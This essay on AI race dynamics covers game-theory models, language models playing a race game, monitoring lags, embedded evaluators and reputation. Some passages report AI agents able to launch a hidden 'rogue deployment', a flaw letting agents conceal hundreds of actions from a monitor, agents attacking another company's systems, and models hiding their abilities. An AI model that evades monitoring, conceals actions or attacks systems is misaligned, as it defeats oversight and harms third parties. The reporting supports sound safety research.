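- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which is tit for tat with an unsafe first move.

The researchers chose these strategies to represent the patterns in the data and did not work out which one each participant used. At a maximum risk of 10 or 60 percent, the last strategy and Always Unsafe are both equilibria. At 90 percent, tit for tat is the only equilibrium.

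Always Safe is never an equilibrium, because a rival can beat it with a single unsafe move. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that move creates a setback risk of only 10 percent and wins the rival the whole prize instead of half. Tit for tat does well at high risk because, against an unsafe rival, it stays half a step behind, loses the race and so avoids the setback.

When players strongly favour the more successful strategies, the model predicts unsafe choices almost all the time at 10 and 60 percent and almost never at 90 percent. People did not behave this way, and Fernández Domingos and Han could match the model to the data only by having players choose strategies nearly at random. The fit is therefore weak evidence that people used these four strategies.

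### From online players to companies

Participants in this experiment could earn a bonus of at most £5, and a setback for one did not harm anyone else. An AI disaster could ruin both the winner and the loser, which would give both a reason for restraint that the participants lacked. The participants' indifference between a 60 and a 90 percent maximum risk is therefore weak evidence of how executives would respond to a danger to their own companies and families.

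The participants also decided alone and anonymously, and could not talk to each other. A company has a board that can overrule its managers, investors who may press for speed, and lawyers who worry about liability. Some of these would make a company more careful than a person playing online and others less, so it is hard to say whether the experiment overstates or understates how careful companies would be.

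Each player also saw the rival's choice, earnings and progress after every round. Companies with less information about their rivals might react to rumours, or not react at all.

Patterns that recur in different experiments, such as copying a rival's last move, are more likely to carry over to companies than the exact percentages are. For example, a 58 percent rate of unsafe choices among online participants is not an estimate of how often AI developers will cut corners.

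### Language models as players

Researchers could run many more races if AI models could replace human participants. In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). They compared 60 sequences of play from each model with 340 from the human participants.

To see what drove the choices, the researchers trained a statistical program to predict each next move from the game so far. The last column shows the share of the program's predictive weight placed on the rival's previous move.

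| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Weight on the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 48% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe moves at almost the same rate as people, but its rival's last move hardly helped to predict its own. Claude Sonnet 5's moves depended on its rival's last move about as much as people's did, but it made unsafe moves far less often. The figure for how much Claude Opus 5 depended on its rival's move is misleading. Opus 5 almost always made unsafe moves at low risk and almost never at high risk, and because it played against a copy of itself, its rival's move mostly reflected the same risk level.

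People also varied much more than the models did. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns, and people showed all of them. Claude Opus 5 used only two, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. A thousand runs of one model are therefore a poor substitute for a thousand people, or for several companies with different cultures and leaders.

Small changes in a model's instructions could outweigh everything else. Telling a model that it represented a very risk-tolerant executive instead of a very cautious one raised its rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to unsafe play. Experiments that put such a description in the prompt may mostly measure how the model responds to it.

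Models may also play without understanding what is happening in the game. Pham and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, 685 test questions about the race. It was correct 97 percent of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22 percent when updating the state of the game and 17 percent when calculating expected payoffs. They did not give this test to the seven models in the table, which may well do better.

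The version with more players used only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, in 180 races.

| Number of players | GPT-5-nano, unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither GPT-5-nano nor GPT-5.4-nano became steadily less safe as the number of rivals increased. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these races cannot isolate the effect of competition. When the prompt gave GPT-5-nano no character description, 33 percent of its choices were unsafe when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. When the prompt described a more risk-tolerant executive, the model was instead unsafe more often when leading than when last. GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices about 85 percent of the time, whatever its position.

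Language models can help researchers find mistakes in an experiment's design before people take part. They cannot yet reliably predict what people would do, let alone what companies would do.

### Experts around a table

Simulation games replace solitary players with small teams that can negotiate, make promises and deceive one another. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game they ran between 2020 and 2024. Teams usually represented the American and Chinese governments and one AI company from each country. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, and in at least ten of them more than half the players worked in AI development or governance.

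The company teams told governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves. Few sessions produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When teams did reach an agreement, the facilitator could ask each one in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a large research capacity chose to break the agreement. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every session.

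That last result is striking because many of the players knew the risks well, but they had reasons within the game to go ahead. Each team had victory conditions, and a session lasted less than five hours on average, so a team that waited might never get another turn. Real companies have shown some restraint, as when Anthropic reportedly delayed training, though Anthropic was not facing a final move.

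The evidence is also informal. Three facilitators who had helped design the game relied largely on their own recollections, with written reports from only 17 of the 43 sessions. They did not count how many agreements failed or compare sessions under different rules.

In the facilitators' experience, the best outcomes came when teams recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strict ways to check compliance. The facilitators made defection harder when teams had put more effort into verification. Even so, players rarely prioritised audits of AI companies.

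## What rivals can see of each other's work

AI companies see much less of each other's work than the players in the online race experiment did. They can test a rival's released products, but they usually cannot see its strongest internal model, its current training run or how careful the rival is.

A company deciding whether to hold back would like to know three things, and each affects restraint differently.

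- Compliance, or whether a rival is keeping its promise. A company that can see a breach can respond to it, which makes the breach less tempting.
- Capability, or how far along a rival is. This tells a company whether cutting corners could change who wins, so it can either calm a race or inflame it.
- Danger, or how likely the technology is to cause a disaster. This changes which game the companies believe they are in.

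If a rival's new model breaks into a well-defended network during a test, other companies learn from that one piece of news that such models are dangerous, that the rival is ahead, and perhaps that it exceeded an agreed limit.

### When bad luck looks like cheating

Companies that promise restraint will often have to judge each other's compliance from indirect signs. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed a similar problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). In their model, several firms agree to limit their output to keep the price high, but each firm sees only the market price and not how much the others produce. Because weak demand also lowers the price, a firm can't tell from a low price alone whether a rival cheated.

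In Green and Porter's equilibrium, whenever the market price falls below a trigger price the firms have chosen, they all return to competitive output for a fixed number of periods and then resume cooperation. No firm cheats in this equilibrium, so each price war punishes firms that did nothing wrong, and they all know it. They have to carry out the punishment anyway, because if they excused low prices, a firm could produce more and blame weak demand.

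The same logic works with the standard payoffs and δ = 0.9. Suppose two companies agree on restraint and watch for a public warning sign, such as a surprisingly strong release. The sign appears with probability a when both hold back and with probability b when one of them races. After a sign, both race for a fixed number of rounds. Let V be the value of the agreement while it holds and W its value when a punishment begins. Defecting brings T − R at once but makes punishment more likely, so restraint pays when

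δ(b − a)(V − W) ≥ T − R.

| Chance of a false alarm (a) | Chance that a defection raises the alarm (b) | Shortest punishment that deters | Share of rounds honest companies spend racing | Value of the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 2 rounds | 0% | 30.0 |
| 2% | 90% | 2 rounds | 4% | 29.3 |
| 10% | 60% | 4 rounds | 29% | 25.3 |

If false alarms occur in 10 percent of rounds and the sign reveals fewer than about 31 percent of defections, even permanent punishment cannot deter defection.

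False alarms would probably do more harm among AI companies than among the firms in Green and Porter's model. After a price war the market recovers, but the capability gained in a race started by mistake remains, and so may the danger that comes with it. The market price in the model is also public, so all the firms know when a punishment starts and ends. AI companies often see different evidence about their rivals. If company A reacts to a rumour that company B never heard, B will see an unprovoked defection and may retaliate, as happens between two tit-for-tat players when one defects by mistake. An outside assessor who told both companies the same thing at the same time would remove that source of confusion.

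### How long a company can race unseen

A firm gains more from a breach if its rivals learn of it late, even when the breach is unmistakable. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a monitoring lag to their model of two firms that can race or keep pace with safety. A new capability becomes visible, and starts to bring profit and danger, only when the firm deploys it, L units of time after developing it. A firm that secretly starts racing gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it cannot go faster than the defector, so the lead is permanent.

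Let B(L) be what the defector gets, per unit of initial profit, if its rival paces until it notices and then races forever. With a constant hazard λ,

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ exp(−(r − α + βg + λ)s) ds + exp(β(1 − g)L) × ∫ exp(−(r − α + β + λ)s) ds,

where the second integral runs from L to infinity. The first term is the profit while the rival is still pacing. The second is the profit from the race that follows, and the factor in front of it measures how much the permanent lead adds.

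With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.9, joint pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40, and the formula becomes

B(L) = 0.4167 − 0.0718 × exp(−2.4L).

If rivals notice a defection immediately, the defector gets 0.345, the value of a joint race. The defector gets 0.395 if they notice after a lag of 0.5, and 0.410 after a lag of 1. Secret racing and pacing are equally good at a lag of about 0.61, so pacing can last only if rivals notice a defection sooner than that. In 0.61 units of time, a joint race in this example would raise profits by about 84 percent. The numbers are illustrative and don't show how many months an AI company could safely go unobserved.

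The longest tolerable lag depends heavily on the hazard. With the other values unchanged, it is as follows.

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

Quick detection therefore matters only in the middle of the range. Below that, the threat of a joint race doesn't deter anyone, and above it, no threat is needed. Joint racing is also an equilibrium however long detection takes, so quick detection makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

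The model leaves out one advantage of secrecy. A developer can use an unreleased AI system to speed up its own research, so B(L) understates the benefit of racing in secret. But a system used only inside the company may already be dangerous, and a developer that knows this has more reason to hold back.

Better monitoring can also make cooperation harder before it makes it easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot start again, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. If the news is very slow, a firm that stops alone cannot expect its rival to follow in time, so racing forever is an equilibrium. If the news is quicker, a firm is tempted to keep going until it sees that its rival has stopped. When the firms trust each other only moderately, better monitoring can therefore destroy the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, and only a further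 improvement restores it.

### When knowing a rival's position raises the danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information could make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Suppose every team knows every other team's skill, and the leader is ahead of its closest rival by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is hostility. The rival prefers to overtake when es is greater than Δ, so the leader can safely choose no more than

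s = Δ/e,

or full safety if Δ is at least e. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8, while a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.2 and leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the danger increases as teams learn more about their own capabilities and each other's. The model's results for two teams support the claim about teams' own capabilities more firmly than the claim about their rivals' capabilities.

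| Hostility (e) | Weight of skill (μ) | Disaster risk if no team knows any skill level | If each team knows only its own | If both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest in every row when teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, because no team then knows that it is weak enough to need a gamble or close enough for a small gamble to work. AI companies cannot return to that state, since they know much about their own progress. Once each team knows its own skill, learning the other's can increase the danger, reduce it or leave it unchanged.

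The effect depends on how close the teams are in skill. In an example with e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the leader's skill is 0.9. If each team knows only its own skill, the chance of disaster is 40 percent, whatever the follower's skill. If both learn that the follower's skill is 0.85, the chance rises to 90 percent. If they learn that it is 0.3, the follower stops trying to overtake and the chance falls to zero.

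Emery-Xu, Park and Trager reached a similar result with a model in which a lead improves the odds of winning but does not guarantee victory. They found that revealing capabilities leads rivals to take more risks if they discover they are close and fewer if they discover a large gap. Whether disclosure reduces the danger on average therefore depends on how often it reveals a close race and how much a small lead is worth.

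### Revealing pace without revealing position

These findings are compatible with the case for monitoring. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot respond to one another, so learning a rival's position can only help them decide how much risk to take. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, monitoring also deters defection because firms can respond to what they see their rivals do.

Pace is the change in capability over time, so a company that knows its rival's exact capability in March and in June also knows its pace. But an assessor could confirm that a company advanced no faster than agreed without revealing its starting capability. Rivals would then know enough to respond to a breach while learning little about whether a small gamble could put them ahead.

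Announcing only large gaps in order to calm a race would not work for long, because companies would infer from the absence of an announcement that the race was close.

Information about danger is usually safer to share. Credible evidence can convince a company that doubts the hazard, but it can also suggest the hazard is smaller than expected and persuade a cautious company to speed up. A finding about danger may also reveal how to build a stronger system, in which case an assessor has to describe the risk without describing the method.

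### What outsiders have seen of internal models

Released products give rivals an incomplete and late picture of a developer's capability. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that outsiders have limited knowledge of how companies use their most capable models internally. It recommends that developers write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially stronger or riskier model internally. Such a report would come earlier than one tied to a public release.

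The broadest look inside the companies so far is the Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to some unpublished information, including how they used those models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. The report is mainly evidence about danger, but it also gives the four companies a common account of a risk they share, from an assessor that saw more of their work than they could see of each other's.

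Reviews of single companies have gone into more detail. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, Anthropic supplied internal documents, answered written questions and let key employees give interviews (METR, 2025). For a later review of the risks from automated research, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). METR (2026) also read the full text of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6 and judged publicly whether the redactions were reasonable, which gave readers an outsider's opinion of what was missing without letting them see it.

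Some of these assessments gave the developer a good deal of control. METR (2026) disclosed that it had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the results. A rival reading that post cannot tell what OpenAI would have refused to approve.

The reviews may also be too slow for a pacing agreement. METR based the Frontier Risk Report on work in February and March and published it on 19 May. Its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report appeared on 20 October and 5 November, according to METR's publications list. If a rival learned of a breach only from such documents, the monitoring lag would be about two or three months. An assessor could shorten the lag by reporting a breach immediately and publishing the full analysis later.

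### Embedded evaluators, promised and delivered

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, independent assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer's internal systems and practices. They were to check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any commitment on pace. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same.

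OpenAI had already tried a limited version of this. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI escorted both researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the building. The researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary about ten weeks after the exercise ended, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked this.

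Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October, after negotiations over how much control the companies would keep. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a recurring dispute was over information that a company considers crucial intellectual property but that may also be relevant to how dangerous its models are. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quoted OpenAI's promise of "deep access", which included model checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with staff, depending on what each evaluation needed.

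| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees with employee-level access; SecureBio and Accenture's AI business Faculty at an earlier stage | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Subject | METR may examine risks, incidents and company practices | Each organisation has an agreed topic, such as misbehaviour in one large training run |
| Duration | Promised as ongoing | Four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce in the first phase |
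| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Access depends on the topic, with limits on which staff evaluators can talk to |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise | Terms vary; Apollo will publish two reports subject to redactions, while Transluce cannot publish results about models used only internally |

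Anthropic has come closer to what it promised. The most important information it has not shared is its models' architecture, which could matter for judging how quickly they are improving. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic feared leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it would generally try to share these details when there was a strong reason. The evaluation team is also separated from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

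In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator thezvi welcomed OpenAI's agreements and thought the four organisations well chosen, but judged that the agreements fall further short. They are brief pilots that give evaluators no access to the company's internal messages and do not check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The last gap matters for cooperation between rivals, because an evaluator who studies only how a model behaves cannot vouch for the company's compliance. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and plans further work with Transluce, with broader access, in early 2027.

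In November, Amodei (2026) proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. By early December, thezvi judged that neither company was providing full employee-like access, largely because both had intellectual property to protect.

Even full access would leave two other weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, who may hesitate to offend a company that can end the relationship. Small teams also cannot read everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab, and noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners. It would still be much easier for six people to verify a narrow claim, such as the size of the largest training run, than to certify that a company is safe.

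### Chips, staff and whistleblowers

Records of computing use are the most promising way to check a limit on training. Developers train large models on many specialised chips at once, which leaves traces in scheduling systems, electricity bills and invoices. If companies agreed that no training run may use more than 120 million chip-hours (50,000 chips for 100 days), an evaluator could compare the number of chips each company owns or rents with its records of how it used them.

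The records would need to be nearly complete. If a company has 500,000 chips and its records account for 95 percent of their time, the missing 5 percent equals 25,000 chips running continuously, enough to complete a 120-million-chip-hour run in 200 days. A company could also rent chips through a partner or describe one large run as several small ones. Compute records do not reveal better algorithms either, so a company that learned to get the same capability from half the chip-hours could double its pace without exceeding the limit.

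Companies guard these records closely. Anthropic regards information about its compute and training as commercially sensitive, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Outsiders can see some signs, such as the construction of a data centre, which indicate how much a company could train but not what it is training.

Researchers who change employers bring knowledge of their former company's work, including a sense of how far it has got. Rivals can therefore learn about one another without a formal arrangement, but the information is late and limited to what the person worked on. Former employees also usually owe their old company confidentiality, so a company that learns from a new hire that a rival has broken an agreement between them may be unable to prove it to anyone else. It could respond by racing, but other companies might then think it was the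 first to break the agreement.

Whistleblowers can reveal things that records don't show, such as a secret project or an instruction to mislead evaluators. How well they deter a breach depends on how many people would know about it. If 50 employees know of a breach and each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given quarter, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. If only 10 know, it is 18 percent. Large training runs involve many people, so they are harder to hide than an algorithmic improvement known only to a small group.

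A company can lower those chances by making employees afraid to talk. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the summer's Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems. According to thezvi, OpenAI's stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more cautious with evaluators. Under its agreement, Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

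### What an evaluator could certify

An evaluator working for a group of rivals could answer questions the companies had agreed on beforehand, mostly with yes or no, without telling them what it had seen.

| Statement to rivals | What stays secret | What the evaluator could miss |
|---|---|---|
| No training run exceeded the agreed chip-hours | The size, design and purpose of each run | Unrecorded chips and better algorithms |
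| No internal model passed the agreed capability threshold | Exact scores and training methods | Abilities the test does not cover, or a model that hides what it can do |
| The company paused within the agreed time after a warning sign | The product it delayed | The same work continuing under another name |
| The company followed its stated safety procedures | The technical details of its safeguards | Decisions that staff made outside the records |

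The second statement is the hardest to support. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers let assessors examine how much AI is speeding up the growth of their internal capabilities. This would give direct evidence of pace, but it requires judgement, whereas checking chip-hours is mostly accounting. Anthropic wants evaluators who can recognise when a test has failed, for instance because a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims.

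Even a yes-or-no result on whether a company has passed a threshold reveals something about its progress. If rivals know the threshold is difficult, a yes lets them infer that the company has come at least that far. Companies could limit this disclosure by using a few broad thresholds and reporting at fixed intervals, though longer intervals would lengthen the monitoring lag. Competition law may also restrict what rivals can learn about one another's plans, even through an evaluator.

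An evaluator can deter defection without catching every breach. In the example with δ = 0.9, if false alarms occur in 1 percent of rounds, the threat of a permanent return to racing deters defection as long as the evaluator detects at least about 13 percent of breaches. If false alarms occur in 10 percent of rounds, it must detect at least 31 percent. Both figures apply only if retaliation can still hurt the defector. If one hidden training run could give a company a lead its rivals cannot challenge, the evaluator would have to detect that run before it finished.

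## How far reputation can hold developers to their promises

Catching a company breaking a promise deters companies only if someone acts on the finding. Rivals can respond by racing, but that makes the technology more dangerous for everyone. Damage to the company's reputation is a safer penalty, because customers, recruits or governments treat it worse without speeding up development. Game theorists have described two ways reputation can keep a self-interested player to its word. The player may want its partner to keep believing it might be honest, or it may want third parties to reward it for having cooperated.

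### Keeping up an appearance of honesty

If both players know which round is last, and each is certain that the other is self-interested, backward reasoning leads them to defect from the start. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a small doubt about the other player's self-interest can restore cooperation for most of the game. In their model, player B thinks there is a small probability h that player A is an honest type, meaning one that always plays tit for tat. Otherwise A is strategic and maximizes its own payoff.

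If a strategic A defects after B has cooperated, B learns that A is strategic, because tit for tat would never do this, and both defect in every remaining round. A gains once but loses all later cooperation, so while many rounds remain it does better to imitate the honest type. Even if B suspects that A is pretending, it still has reason to cooperate, because A will retaliate just as an honest player would.

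With the standard payoffs, the result guarantees that A imitates tit for tat while more than 2 + 6/h rounds remain. This threshold is 62 rounds if h is 10 percent and 602 if h is 1 percent, however long the game is. In a game of 10,000 rounds, a 1 percent chance of honesty can therefore sustain cooperation for over nine tenths of the rounds. A race with a few large steps is much less favourable to cooperation. With 10 rounds left, the guarantee requires h to be above 75 percent, although the bound is loose and cooperation may survive with less.

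A record of cooperation is little evidence of A's honesty while A has reason to pretend. Honest and strategic players behave identically during that time, so B's estimate of h, the probability that A is honest, doesn't change however often A cooperates. A company may therefore break a promise that is hard to keep even after keeping a hundred easy ones.

Kreps and colleagues also found that cooperation can last even if B knows that A is strategic, as long as A isn't sure that B knows. A keeps pretending otherwise, and B plays along because B profits too.

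The result is weaker if the players doubt each other's preferences instead. Suppose each thinks the other might prefer joint restraint to racing alone, as in a stag hunt. They may then cooperate until near the end, but this isn't guaranteed, and if only one player's preferences are in doubt, both defect throughout. A company may therefore gain more from a reputation for matching a rival's restraint or racing than from one for good intentions.

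Andreoni and Miller tested the model in an experiment in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and concluded that it appeared to predict behaviour well.

### When third parties keep score

Many who could reward a careful developer are not its rivals and may deal with it only once. Under indirect reciprocity, a player who helps someone later gets help from somebody else who knows about it. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) models this with random pairs in which one player can give help that lowers its own payoff by c and raises the other's by b. Helping raises the giver's image score by one, and refusing lowers it by one.

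In one simulation, 100 players had an average of 2.5 encounters per generation and almost never met the same partner twice. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1, and players with higher payoffs had more offspring. By generation 166, every player's strategy was to help anyone with a score of at least zero.

Cooperation depends on how often players know each other's scores. Suppose everyone helps partners with a good score and gives unknown partners the benefit of the doubt. A cooperator then gets b and pays c, on average, for each time it gives and receives. A defector pays nothing but gets help only from players who don't know its score. If the chance of knowing is k, cooperation pays when

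b − c > (1 − k)b, or k > c/b.

If help costs 1 and is worth 4, players need to know more than a quarter of their partners' scores.

Cooperation did not last when Nowak and Sigmund added occasional random changes of strategy. Players who helped everyone gradually replaced those who checked scores, which let defectors return until stricter players displaced them again. Similarly, if the public stopped checking on AI companies after several quiet years, the companies could start breaking their promises.

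Image scoring also penalizes a player for refusing to help a defector. If company A stops sharing safety findings with B because B broke a promise, an observer who sees only the refusal may think worse of A. Other scoring rules treat such a refusal as justified, but they work best when everyone has the same information. In 2018 Christian Hilbe and colleagues tested eight of these rules with players who formed private and sometimes mistaken opinions, and most of the rules became unstable. Once two players disagree about a third, they also disagree about whether others treated that player fairly, so a single error can spread. An evaluator's public finding helps by giving observers the same facts, even if they judge them differently.

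### How large a temptation reputation can outweigh

Suppose a company gains G once by breaking a promise. Others find out with probability q, and from the next period on the company loses profit F in every period. That loss is worth δF + δ²F + …, or δF/(1 − δ), today. Breaking the promise therefore doesn't pay as long as

G ≤ qδF/(1 − δ).

The right side is the largest temptation that reputation can outweigh. With F = 2, it takes the following values.

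| Chance of exposure (q) | Ceiling on G at δ = 0.9 | Ceiling on G at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 9 | 1 |
| 100% | 18 | 2 |

A company that may run out of money before the next period has a low δ, so its reputation restrains it least. The penalty is also weaker if customers and recruits soon forgive a breach. If they forgive it after four periods, the ceiling at q = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 falls from 9 to about 3.1.

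The wording of the promise also matters. If people who learn what the company did agree only half the time that it broke its promise, the effective q is halved, and the ceiling falls from 9 to 4.5.

In a race, G and F may be linked, although the formula treats them as separate. A breach that puts a company far ahead brings a large G and can also reduce F, because customers who disapprove may have no comparable product to switch to. Reputation is therefore better at preventing many small breaches than a single decisive one.

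### Who would punish a developer

F depends on who reacts to a breach, and each group has reasons to hesitate.

| Group | What it can withhold | Why it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Sales | They may not notice the breach, or may prefer the faster company's product |
| Recruits and staff | Scarce skills | Pay and the chance to work on the strongest systems may matter more to them |
| Investors | Money | A breach that speeds up development may raise the company's value |
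| Insurers | Cover, or low premiums | They cannot easily price vague promises or very large disasters |
| Rivals | Safety findings and their own restraint | Racing in response endangers them too |
| Governments | Contracts and legal approval | They may want the company to be less restrictive |

Recruits and governments are probably the most effective at holding developers to their promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public assessments, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

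But a government customer can punish a company for keeping to its limits. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety.

Developers that break their promises can face fines as well as a loss of reputation. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own safety framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Even the maximum is small for a company that trains frontier models. Companies can also put their legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements, while its voluntary Preparedness Framework can use different definitions and go further. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also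 wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53. If penalties apply only to the legal document, the more ambitious promises still depend on reputation.

### Does a careful company pull others up?

Amodei believes that reputation can push developers to improve their safety practices as well as deter them from breaking promises. In what he calls a "race to the top", a careful company publishes safety methods that others can adopt and shows that a company can act responsibly and still succeed commercially. Competition for staff and customers then pushes rivals to match its practices.

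Amodei's main example is recruiting. He writes that many candidates joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that similar effects sometimes occur with customers and the media.

Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. thezvi's reply mainly argues that by racing towards superintelligence to lead on safety, Anthropic encourages its rivals to do both. If even the best safety practices are inadequate, as he believes, the added racing does more harm than the safety practices do good, particularly since Amodei concedes that a company can exert some of this influence without being first. thezvi also doubts that the recruiting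 signal is always accurate. Candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

The recruiting story is one chief executive's account of his own company, and he gives no figures for how many rivals changed their practices. The spread of safety policies gives it some support. Companies began publishing them voluntarily in September 2023, and twelve had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Governments had also asked for such policies by then, so competition was not the only cause.

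Stelling and colleagues provide a better test because they compared the contents of the twelve policies, scoring each against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve policies on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Competition had thus not led companies to copy each other's best commitments, and even the leader could have gained 20 percentage points by doing so.

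The mechanism probably works best for practices that recruits value and rivals can easily copy. Slowing development is harder and may not appeal to ambitious researchers, so success with smaller practices does not show that rivals would match a slowdown.

### What became of the promises of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored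 zero.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, not that the company broke its promise. Most of the commitments did not require disclosure, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. A high score doesn't prove that the promise changed the company's behavior either, since it might have done the same things anyway. The study shows most clearly that outsiders often could not tell whether a company had complied. Wang and colleagues blame vague wording and the lack of monitoring.

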